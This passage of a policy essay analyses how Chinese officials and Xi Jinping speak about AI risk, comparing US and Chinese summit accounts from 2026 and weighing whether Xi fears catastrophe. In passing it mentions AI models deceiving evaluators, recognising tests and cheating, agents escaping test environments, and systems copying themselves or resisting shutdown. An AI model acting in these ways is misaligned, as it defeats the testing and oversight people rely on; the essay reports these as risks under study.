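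Guo's reply the next day sounded quite different. After the daily briefing, a Bloomberg reporter asked him to expand on the previous day's answer and to say how China assessed risks such as the use of AI to make biological weapons, according to a report on the Chinese site Sina. PTI presented his reply as a response to American researchers who had warned that AI might kill everyone, but the question was narrower than that.

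The business outlet Yicai carried the full Chinese reply. In it, Guo echoed Xi's July sentence about loss of control and said that China took "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. He said that a few countries or companies could hardly find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel. He did not mention biological weapons, extinction or a slowdown.

The reply committed China to nothing new. Officials had time to prepare it, because the question came after the briefing and the ministry posted the answer on its website, so they probably left out biological weapons on purpose. But they also chose to restate the danger instead of repeating Monday's complaint. Guo used the line about a few countries or companies to reject Amodei's plan without denying that AI might get out of control.

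### The Washington summit in two versions

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Three days before the two presidents met, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met his Chinese counterpart in New York, mainly to discuss AI. Bessent said that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of incidents. Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’* reports that China's commerce ministry confirmed its senior trade negotiators had held the talks. Trade negotiators are practised at trading concessions, which would help if AI safety is to be part of a wider bargain, but that skill is less useful for working out how to test a deceptive model.

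On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote on social media that AI would be a big topic. "I want to leave it exactly where it is. That is China's position also," he added. A few hours later, beside him at the White House, Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control". Both governments then published accounts of the visit.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | The two countries "established" it; next exchange "by November" | They "agree on the establishment" of it; next exchange in November |
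| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed to establish | Agreed to establish |
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) throughout |
| Limits on AI | Trump wants to leave it as it is and says China does too | Xi says that it "must be kept under human control" |

The first two rows are well supported. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026), closely matches *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Neither government could easily deny later that it had agreed to a dialogue and a channel.

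The third row looks like a claim by one side only, with the American version presenting a polite refusal to argue as agreement. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" his new name for AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording". Xinhua's Chinese list of the outcomes kept the old name.

Trump's claim about China's position is harder to judge because "it" could mean several things. If he meant that neither country would slow its leading developers, China had said nothing in public that contradicted him. Guo had passed up a chance to support a slowdown ten days earlier, and Xi did not ask for one in Washington. If Trump meant that China wanted no new rules, he was wrong. In July Xi had called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems, and his diplomats want a global framework under the United Nations, which Trump had rejected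 that same week. Trump posted his claim before his talks with Xi, so he can't have been reporting what Xi said in them.

Chinese officials also chose how to report what the other side said. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi tells Trump that the two countries should "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". Stan (2026) points out in *‘Always under human control’* that the same readout has Trump saying that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. The White House had published no readout by the next morning. That Saturday, Trump told reporters that America was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Each government's account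 is a reasonable source for what its own leader said, but it is weak evidence of what the other leader thinks.

Xi's demand for human control is not on China's own list of eight outcomes, though the list includes matters as minor as the loan of two giant pandas to the Atlanta zoo. So China either did not seek American agreement to the demand or did not get it.

A missing item does not always mean that the leaders disagreed, though. After the two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, the American fact sheet claimed that they had agreed Iran could not have a nuclear weapon. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* reports that Chinese statements did not confirm this. In September the Chinese list did include Iran, but with the softer wording that it should "honor its commitment" not to develop such weapons. The earlier American claim may have been roughly right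 but stronger than anything China was ready to publish.

The incident channel, an American idea that China accepted, is the most promising result of the visit. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said beforehand that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffs it and how much each government cares about it. On 28 September a foreign journalist suggested to Guo that the arrangement was closer to the limited American approach to AI safety than to China's broader one, and asked whether China was changing its position. Guo answered that China still wanted the United Nations in the main role and was also willing to talk to Washington, China Review News reports.

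China gives up little by agreeing to such a channel but might give up more by using it. If Chinese officials told Washington that a Chinese model had escaped its developer's control, they would be giving a rival an embarrassing secret for the sake of safety. A government indifferent to the danger would be unlikely to do that.

### An unnamed American official

The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* is one of the few sources on the thinking behind these texts. In it, a US official says Xi's remarks at the White House reflected growing concern within China about whether either government could contain AI.

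The official may know things that outsiders do not, since American negotiators had just spent time with Chinese ones and some officials read intelligence reports. The remark also conflicts with Trump's message that day that China was happy to leave AI alone, so the official was at least not simply repeating the president's line.

But the newspaper does not give the official's department or explain how the official knew. The official may have seen a secret report, heard something informally from a Chinese negotiator, or only read Xi's speeches, in which case the remark adds no information. "Within China" is also vague. The remark would be true even if only scientists and regulators were worried, and their published texts already show that they are. The official may also have had a motive for speaking to the press. The administration was divided over AI, and Bessent's side favoured modest guardrails.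 Anyone who wanted Trump to take the talks seriously had a reason to tell reporters that the Chinese were worried.

The remark is therefore only weak evidence that the leaders are concerned. It would be stronger evidence if a second official, from a department with no stake in the talks, described a specific conversation or document.

### The promise nobody wrote down

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use their new dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Chinese officials had spoken only of exchanging views.

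Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that they had reached a much more specific agreement, that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He later described it as an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, quotes both statements.

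The first promise would forbid a ship's defences to shoot down an incoming missile automatically, which some navies already allow because people react too slowly. The second would forbid little that a general is likely to want, because people already launch major operations. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. He thought commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends unless the two governments define which decisions must stay with humans.

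VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. In the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asks for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. Neither that account nor the summary of Xinhua's report in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) mentions military decisions.

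Xi may have agreed to this in private and preferred not to publish it. Or he may have repeated his usual sentence about human control, and Bessent may have thought it covered the armed forces. The second explanation seems a little more likely, because China published its promise on nuclear weapons in 2024 and so is sometimes willing to put such things in writing. But Chinese summaries omit a great deal, as the January readout of Xi's Politburo speech showed, and Bessent is unlikely to have invented the whole subject.

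Outsiders can establish only that Xi again asked for human control and that a senior American said the two leaders had applied it to military AI. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Without a written text, neither government could show that the other had broken the understanding.

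### Other reasons to sound worried

China has at least four motives for making such statements that are unrelated to fear of a catastrophe. The clearest is opposition to American export controls. Chinese officials raised the controls in Geneva, and Xi did so in Lima, where he condemned a "small yard" with "high fences", the American policy of guarding a few technologies very closely. In Shanghai he criticised the overuse of national security arguments. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its chip rules again, and two Chinese ministries objected. At the White House, Xi said that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". If AI safety requires cooperation, China can present American controls as an obstacle to safety, which supports its case for getting the chips it wants.

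China also wants to lead the developing countries, which explains much of its preference for the United Nations and the new organisation in Shanghai. That ambition does less to explain why China talks about losing control of AI. A government that mainly wants cheap AI for its clinics and farms has no special need to hear about that risk, though it may think better of a great power that sounds responsible.

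Many Americans suspect that China talks about AI safety to slow the United States down. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," Trump said after the September summit. He may have meant the Chinese, in which case he had changed his mind since telling the public that China also wanted to leave AI as it was, or he may have meant his critics at home. Amodei's essay provides a rough test. The heads of some of America's leading AI companies were asking for a slowdown, which a Chinese government that used safety talk mainly to hold America back should have welcomed. Guo complained instead. Amodei wanted China to slow down too, so the complaint doesn't rule out the motive, but it does suggest that China won't restrain its own AI development in exchange for American restraint.

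China's leaders may also want to reassure foreign customers. Chinese developers compete abroad with cheap, open models, and Bessent has called some Chinese models "dangerous" and said that attackers are using them. A foreign bank choosing between suppliers will want to hear that Chinese AI is safe, reliable and controllable, but it may be put off by hearing that the technology could escape control altogether. This motive therefore explains Xi's oldest phrase better than his newest.

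The concern may still be sincere. A shipping line may lobby for stricter lifeboat rules because it knows that a cheaper competitor can't afford them, and its directors may also be afraid of sinking. But the lobbying is weak evidence of their fear, since they would have lobbied anyway. Better evidence would be the lifeboats on their own ships, or what they write to their own captains.

### The same words at home

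The talk of human control and loss of control does well on the second test. Chinese committees had written both into texts for domestic readers before Xi used them abroad, and he had raised a version of the loss-of-control concern with the Politburo. Even Zhang Jun's stop button resembles a domestic proposal, the "one-click control" that TC260 recommended two years after his speech.

Chinese state television and commercial news sites also reported Guo's reply of 15 September the same day. This is weaker evidence, because Chinese media routinely carry what the foreign ministry says. Xinhua had also reported his complaint about threat narratives to Chinese readers the night before. But the coverage does show that the ministry was not hiding from people in China what it told foreigners.

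Ding's warning at Davos about reckless competition is harder to match with what China's leaders say at home. Three months later, Xi told the Politburo that China should win "superiority" in AI, and in January 2026 he demanded "extraordinary measures" to obtain technologies that foreigners could withhold. The reported promise on military AI has no obvious domestic counterpart either. When Chen Yixin wrote about AI in warfare for Chinese officials, he used American and Israeli actions in Iran as his example.

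## The case for and against calling Xi an AI doomer

Xi got the label "AI doomer" from an August 2024 Economist article headlined "Is Xi Jinping an AI doomer?" The article defined doomers as people who believe that AI, left unchecked, poses an existential risk to humanity. It concluded that Xi had sent his clearest signal yet that he took the doomers' concerns seriously, but it did not plainly call him one. A leader can take those concerns seriously without sharing them.

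### The Economist's argument

The article began with Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, who travelled to Beijing in July 2023, a few months before his death, and warned Xi about the catastrophic risks of AI. American technology executives and former officials then discussed the subject with Chinese counterparts in informal meetings.

The Economist also described a split in China's elite. The "accelerationists" wanted faster progress and light rules. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed programme to build AGI, thought AI was as important as Mao's drive for nuclear weapons and satellites. Yin Hejun, the science minister, revived the old Party saying that development is the best guarantee of security. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Zhang Ya-Qin were on the other side, and all thought AI might threaten the human race. Ministries disagreed too. The industry ministry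 had drawn attention to safety, while the science ministry and the economic planners favoured speed, and most security officials worried more about falling behind America.

Only Xi could settle such a dispute, so The Economist looked for signs of his opinion and found three. He sent Yao a letter of praise in June 2024. In July, the Central Committee's Third Plenum listed AI risks alongside biohazards and natural disasters. And a study guide that Xi reportedly edited told officials to "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety" and connected AI with "the fate of all mankind".

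Kissinger's warning shows that Xi heard the argument, but does not show what he thought of it. The warning also cannot have started China's official talk of losing control of AI, because Xi received Kissinger on 20 July 2023, two days after China's ambassador, speaking at the United Nations, had compared AI to a runaway wild horse.

The elite was split over AI, but not neatly by whether people feared extinction. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* describes advisers who call AI a new "engine" of growth and sceptics who worry about jobs, safety and wasted money. A provincial official who thinks his colleagues are wasting money on AI is a sceptic, but he may never have thought about human extinction. The split is also little evidence of which side Xi took. Xi's letter praised Yao's science, not Yao's fears, so most of The Economist's case depends on the plenum and the study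 guide.

### What the plenum ordered

A Central Committee usually sets economic policy for the years ahead at its third plenum. The decision from the July 2024 plenum has 60 numbered sections, and the order on AI safety is the last clause of section 51. The order is twelve characters long in Chinese (建立人工智能安全监管制度).

Translators have disagreed about the clause. The Party's own English version is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", and Sheehan's more literal one is "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Interpret: China's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, a translation of the study guide that the American think tank CSIS published, renders *anquan* in this one clause as both "safety" and "security". The question in the heading is about a regulatory system for "AI safety", but in the first line of the answer,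 the Central Committee orders an "AI security regulatory system".

The official English is also a little too soft. "Oversight" could mean only monitoring, whereas *jianguan* (监管) is the ordinary Chinese word for what regulators do to banks or food companies. So the Central Committee ordered officials to regulate AI for safety or security, but it did not say which agency should do this, by when, or against which dangers.

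The clause's position gives some idea of which dangers the Party meant. Section 51 is about public safety and belongs to the part of the decision on national security. It covers emergencies and disaster relief, then workplace accidents, food and drugs, biosafety, cybersecurity and finally AI. The Economist mentioned the two most dramatic items. The passage would have sounded much less like a warning about the end of humanity if the Economist had written that the Party listed AI alongside unsafe food and factory accidents.

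China Media Project traces the idea for the regulatory system back to the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, a proposal that China addressed to other governments. By putting it into a plenum decision, the leaders turned a recommendation to foreign governments into an instruction to their own officials. They wouldn't have needed to do that if they had only wanted to impress foreigners.

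### Was the list routine?

A sceptic can draw the opposite conclusion from the clause's position. Long Party documents contain passages on whatever the leaders are thinking about, but also passages included only so that officials can later show they mentioned a subject. A list of hazards looks like the second kind. On this reading, AI's place beside biohazards and natural disasters shows that the Party considers it a routine item and will not act forcefully on it.

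The sceptic is right that such documents contain a lot of padding. But the Party doesn't necessarily neglect a hazard that it puts on a list. Biosafety is on the same list, and China closed entire cities to stop COVID-19.

Defenders of The Economist's reading can also reply that, however routine the list was, AI had not been on it before. The public safety passages in the Central Committee's comparable decisions of 2013 and 2019 support this. Both cover disasters, workplaces, food and drugs, but neither includes AI.

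It is not true of China's leaders more generally. On 18 November 2021 Xi chaired a Politburo meeting that reviewed a national security strategy for 2021 to 2025, as Neican's *Politburo meeting* (2021) reports. According to Xinhua's Chinese readout, the Politburo called for preventing major workplace accidents, making food and drugs safer and controlling COVID-19. It then called for better governance of "biosecurity, cybersecurity, data security and AI security" (生物安全、网络安全、数据安全、人工智能安全). The plenum's list, 32 months later, was nearly the same and in the same order.

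Hardly anyone would have read this as fear of rogue AI at the time, a year before ChatGPT's release. The same readout put political security first, and *Party pledges to safeguard key interests* (Xu, 2021), the state newspaper's English report, led with a promise never to back down over sovereignty and dignity.

The 2021 readout weakens The Economist's account. AI was already on the list then, so neither Kissinger nor the alarm that followed ChatGPT can have put it there. The 2024 document ranked higher and used stronger wording. In 2021 the Politburo wanted officials to become better at governing AI security, and in 2024 the whole Central Committee told them to establish a system for regulating it. That is a real step, but it could have been part of normal policy development, without China's leaders suddenly changing their minds.

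### What the study guide adds

The two alarming phrases come from the answer to question 97, on why China needs to regulate AI safety. The answer gives three reasons: AI is developing fast, China wants high-quality growth, and China should help lead the global governance of AI.

The phrase about growth belongs to the second reason. The Chinese phrase for what officials should give up is 以牺牲安全为代价的粗放增长, which Interpret: China translates as "extensive growth at the expense of safety". This is less dramatic than "uninhibited growth" but more accurate. "Extensive growth" is an economics term for growth that comes from adding more labour, capital and materials instead of using them better. Chinese officials have criticised it for decades in connection with factories and pollution. The compilers wanted "development and governance at the same time" instead of "development first, governance later",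 so they objected to postponing regulation and did not suggest postponing development.

"The fate of all mankind" comes from the third reason. The Chinese, 人工智能攸关全人类命运, means that AI has a bearing on humanity's destiny, which is weaker than The Economist's wording that AI would determine it. The guide next notes that the United States, the European Union and Britain were all regulating AI, and ends by urging China to take the lead and to oppose American technology barriers. Talk of humanity's destiny is also standard in Chinese diplomacy, and two questions later the guide uses Xi's foreign-policy slogan about a "community of common destiny for humanity".

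The guide lists AI's possible effects as changes in employment, damage to laws and social ethics, invasions of privacy and challenges to the norms of international relations. It does not include loss of control, weapons or extinction. For Xi's view of AI risk, it uses his 2018 formula about "potential risks", so it is poor evidence that he had since changed his mind.

Xi's part in editing it is also uncertain. Interpret: China credits the editing to teams at two publishing houses, one under the Party's propaganda department and the other under its personnel department. The official study materials that he co-edited with other Standing Committee members may have been a companion volume. Even if his name was on the book, he may not have written or carefully read an answer near its end.

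Other parts of the guide help show how much attention AI safety received. According to the answer on climate adaptation, 24 provinces had issued action plans and 39 cities or districts had joined a pilot scheme. The answer on AI has no comparable figures because little had yet been done that could be counted. The answer to question 95 lists 16 fields that national security covers, including the deep sea and the polar regions, but AI is not among them.

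The guide does offer some support for the view that the leaders were worried. It warns that a technology as disruptive as AI may carry dangers that are "difficult to foresee" (难以预料), and says regulators should look for blind spots in every major innovation before anything goes wrong. An official who took this seriously would test models for dangers nobody had yet observed.

Other official and academic explanations of the plenum differ. Sheehan, writing in the same month as The Economist, found a *People's Daily* opinion article that called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose large models controllable, which is close to what safety researchers abroad ask for. *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China* (Zhang and Li, 2025), by two scholars at an institute of industrial economics, presented the same clause partly as a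 way to remove institutional obstacles and release new economic growth. Sheehan concluded that the evidence was mixed and that nobody could yet tell which risks the Party had in mind.

### Four hypotheses

Xi may fear that AI will wipe out or permanently disempower humanity. The Economist came closest to saying that he does, but it only suggested that he was listening to people who have this fear.

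Xi may instead think that loss of control is a serious danger that a competent government can manage, as it manages the risks of nuclear power stations. Brian Tse of Concordia AI has said something similar about Chinese policymakers in general.

"Control" may mostly mean control by the Party and freedom from foreign suppliers. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* attributes China's approach to technology to its history of aggression by foreign powers and internal collapse, and to an authoritarian state's need to control a vast and rapidly changing society. Parts of TC260's first framework, from 2024, fit this explanation. According to China Media Project, the framework warned that AI could upset the "traditional social order" by changing how people think about work, having children and education.

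Finally, Xi may talk about safety mainly because it is useful in diplomacy. Xiaomeng Lu left open a version of this possibility in DigiChina's July 2026 forum.

The table gives what each hypothesis predicts, with a judgement in brackets on whether the public evidence supports the prediction.

| Hypothesis | Speeches | Rules | Spending | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi fears human extinction | He tells officials that AI could end humanity (no sign) | Developers must show that they can control a model before training or releasing it (no) | A large budget for preventing catastrophe (no sign) | China delays its best models or explores a joint slowdown (no sign) |
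| He thinks loss of control is serious but governable | Warnings come with plans for monitoring and for growth (yes) | Guidance first, then binding rules as models improve (partly) | Some safety research, but far more money for development (probably) | Limits on agents and dangerous uses, without a general slowdown (partly) |
| "Control" mostly means Party control and self-reliance | Political security and foreign dependence come first (yes for the security minister, less so for Xi) | The strictest rules cover political content and valuable technology (yes) | Chips and domestic software come before safety research (probably) | Officials block companies for political or strategic reasons (yes) |
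| Safety language mostly serves diplomacy | Many warnings abroad and few at home (no) | Little that binds Chinese developers (partly) | Conferences and new organisations come before testing (partly) | Nothing that costs China much (mostly yes) |

The party control and self-reliance hypothesis has the most successful predictions, but some of them were easy. China censored the internet and worried about foreign chips long before AI chatbots existed, so everybody expected it to do the same with AI. The hypothesis also leaves some warnings unexplained. A leader who cared only about censorship and chips would have had little reason to tell the Politburo that technology might go out of control, and his regulator would have had little reason to warn about models that deceive their evaluators.

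Diplomacy explains well when and where officials made some statements, but not why the idea arose. The most informative evidence against it as an explanation is that officials spoke of human control and loss of control at home before they did so abroad.

None of the extinction hypothesis's predictions has clearly come true, but even if it were true, outsiders would miss some of the evidence. Xi could have talked about extinction in a meeting whose readout left it out, and China could be paying for safety work from a secret budget. A binding rule on all developers would be much harder to hide, so the lack of such rules is stronger evidence against the hypothesis than the lack of speeches.

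### The case for the label

The best argument for calling Xi a doomer starts with the closed Politburo session of January 2026, where he spoke to people he had no need to impress about technology going out of control. On this argument, the public record probably understates what he says in private, since officials cut the passage from the first summary. He has repeatedly asked for early warning and emergency response. He also chairs the Party commission whose office oversees the regulator that has published some of China's most explicit warnings. The argument therefore no longer depends on The Economist's evidence.

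Defenders of the label can also explain why Xi hasn't slowed AI down. Someone who fears a technology can still race to build it if he is convinced that a rival will build it anyway. Several heads of American AI companies have warned that AI could end in disaster while spending billions on more capable models. Xi could likewise be both frightened and ambitious. He may think that an American superintelligence would be at least as dangerous as a Chinese one, and worse for China.

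This is a good reply to the claim that rapid development proves a lack of fear, but it is weaker evidence that the fear exists, because a leader who had never worried about extinction would also race. A leader who did fear extinction should still make choices that would barely weaken China's position in the race. For example, China could require developers to test whether their models resist shutdown, or say that it would consider a slowdown if the United States accepted one too. In September 2026 American executives called for a slowdown, and China's foreign ministry did not take up the idea.

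The label also has fewer supporters than its fame suggests. Sheehan wrote in 2024 that there was growing evidence of concern in China about extreme AI risks, and that this concern seemed to be gaining influence in top policy circles. But he added that the leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States. None of the specialists in DigiChina's July 2026 forum called Xi a doomer.

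### The case against it

Those who reject the label can point out that the 2024 evidence is weaker than it first appears. Most of the list of hazards was three years old, the line about growth used an economist's term, and the AI risks in the study guide mainly concerned jobs, privacy and ethics.

The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024) describes Xi as frustrated by slow innovation and using the plenum as a whole to speed it up. In January 2024 he had told the Politburo that China must break away from its old model of growth. In June he wrote to an AI exhibition about technology's "profound impact" on the economy and on human civilisation. Anyone who reads one clause near the end of the decision as a sign of dread must explain why the rest of it promotes new technology so strongly.

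The measures that followed the plenum were also modest. Seven weeks after the decision's release, TC260 published its first framework, which listed many more ordinary risks before ending with AI competing with humans for control, an item China Media Project called the "final flourish". Officials were not yet enforcing even some of their simple rules. The CAC had required watermarks on AI-generated video since 2022, but some large companies removed them for paying customers, and the authorities seemed to let them. A government that allows this for the sake of revenue is unlikely to be preparing to shut down laboratories.

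Critics of the label can point to Xi's own priorities in 2026. He praised open-source AI the day after a Chinese company released the largest open model yet, and his government has targets for adoption but none for safety. Even after his Shanghai speech, Rebecca Arcesati doubted that China's leaders were worried about alignment, which is almost the only thing a doomer in the usual sense worries about.

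The arguments against calling Xi a doomer do little to show that he dismisses catastrophic risk. He could reject the idea of imminent extinction and still think that AI might one day kill millions of people.

### Where the disagreement is about a word

Some of these disagreements would disappear if people defined "doomer". The Economist's definition concerns what AI would do *if nobody checked it*, whereas most people use the word for someone who thinks disaster may well happen.

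Suppose a leader believes that uncontrolled superintelligent AI would destroy humanity with a probability of 60 per cent. He also believes that governments have only a 5 per cent chance of failing to control it, and that there is no danger if they succeed. (These figures are invented.) His overall estimate of the danger is

0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03, or 3 per cent

A leader who thinks unchecked AI would probably kill everyone, but trusts regulators to keep it in check, could well count as a doomer by The Economist's definition, though the usual definition would make him an optimist. Like Xi, he would call for human control at every opportunity and go on building AI. Two analysts could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether to call him a doomer.

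The label also leads people to confuse belief with policy. A person can think AI poses a large danger and still think a pause would be useless. American commentators often expect a doomer to support a pause, so they take China's push for AI as proof that Xi isn't one.

### Where it is about facts

Even if everyone agreed on a definition, other disagreements would remain, such as whether Xi expects AI much more capable than people to arrive soon, or at all. If he doesn't, he has little reason to fear extinction, even if he thinks such a system could cause it. Helen Toner and Kristy Loke found few signs in the 2025 study session that he was thinking about AGI. The 2026 Five-Year Plan mentions AGI, but as a goal to explore.

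A second is how far he trusts China's controls. In the example above, if the leader learned that models can recognise tests and cheat on them, and so raised the 5 per cent to 50 per cent, his estimate of the danger would rise tenfold, to 30 per cent. TC260 has published this kind of information. Nobody outside the leadership knows whether Xi has read it or heard about it from his staff.

A third question is what Xi would give up for safety. Lu and Kendra Schaefer both saw more attention to safety in his July 2026 speech, but Schaefer also expected China to keep competing vigorously. They had little evidence of what he would give up, because he has not yet had to decide publicly whether to restrict a valuable Chinese model after a serious warning about it. He might choose caution, which might surprise even officials who have heard him mention development and security together for years.

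### How the hypotheses fit together

The four hypotheses are mostly about motives, and a person can have several motives at once. Only the fear that extinction is likely conflicts with confidence that government can manage the danger, and only if Xi holds both views firmly at the same time.

The desire for Party control may even cause concern about AI. A Party that insists on commanding the army, the courts and the press has an obvious reason to dislike AI that nobody controls. Xi could see this without having read any safety research. A system that spreads forbidden opinions poses a very different danger from one that copies itself to avoid deletion, but both are outside the Party's control.

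The same attitude could also make him complacent. If he believes the Party can control anything it chooses to, he may see loss of control as a problem for American companies. Officials who fear for their careers may also hide accidents from him. In that case, the Party's desire for control would lead it to talk a lot about the danger while leaving him poorly informed about it.

A diplomatic motive is just as compatible with the others, since a warning that helps China recruit members for its new organisation may also be sincere.

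### From 2024 to 2026

The right answer may also have changed since The Economist asked the question. In 2024, China's best models were behind America's, and Lu thinks Chinese leaders treated the dangers of the most advanced AI as distant. The plenum clause fits that view well, since it provided for regulation without requiring anyone to act quickly.

By the summer of 2026, Chinese models were close to the frontier, American and Chinese agents had got out of test environments, and Xi was speaking of loss of control. The claim that he sees AI as a serious but governable danger is therefore much better supported than it was in 2024, when it rested largely on what his advisers and regulators had said. The evidence that he fears extinction has improved far less.

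Xi's beliefs may have changed less than his words, however. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that Chinese AI policy has cycled between control and growth since 2017 as leaders' views of the country's technological position and economy have changed. Leaders who think China has nearly caught up can more easily talk about safety, even if they are no more afraid than before.

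Unlike the others, this explanation predicts that Xi would say less about loss of control and more about growth if Chinese developers fell well behind again or the economy weakened badly, even though the models would be more dangerous than they are now. If his concern comes from the technology itself, he should keep raising it in bad years too.
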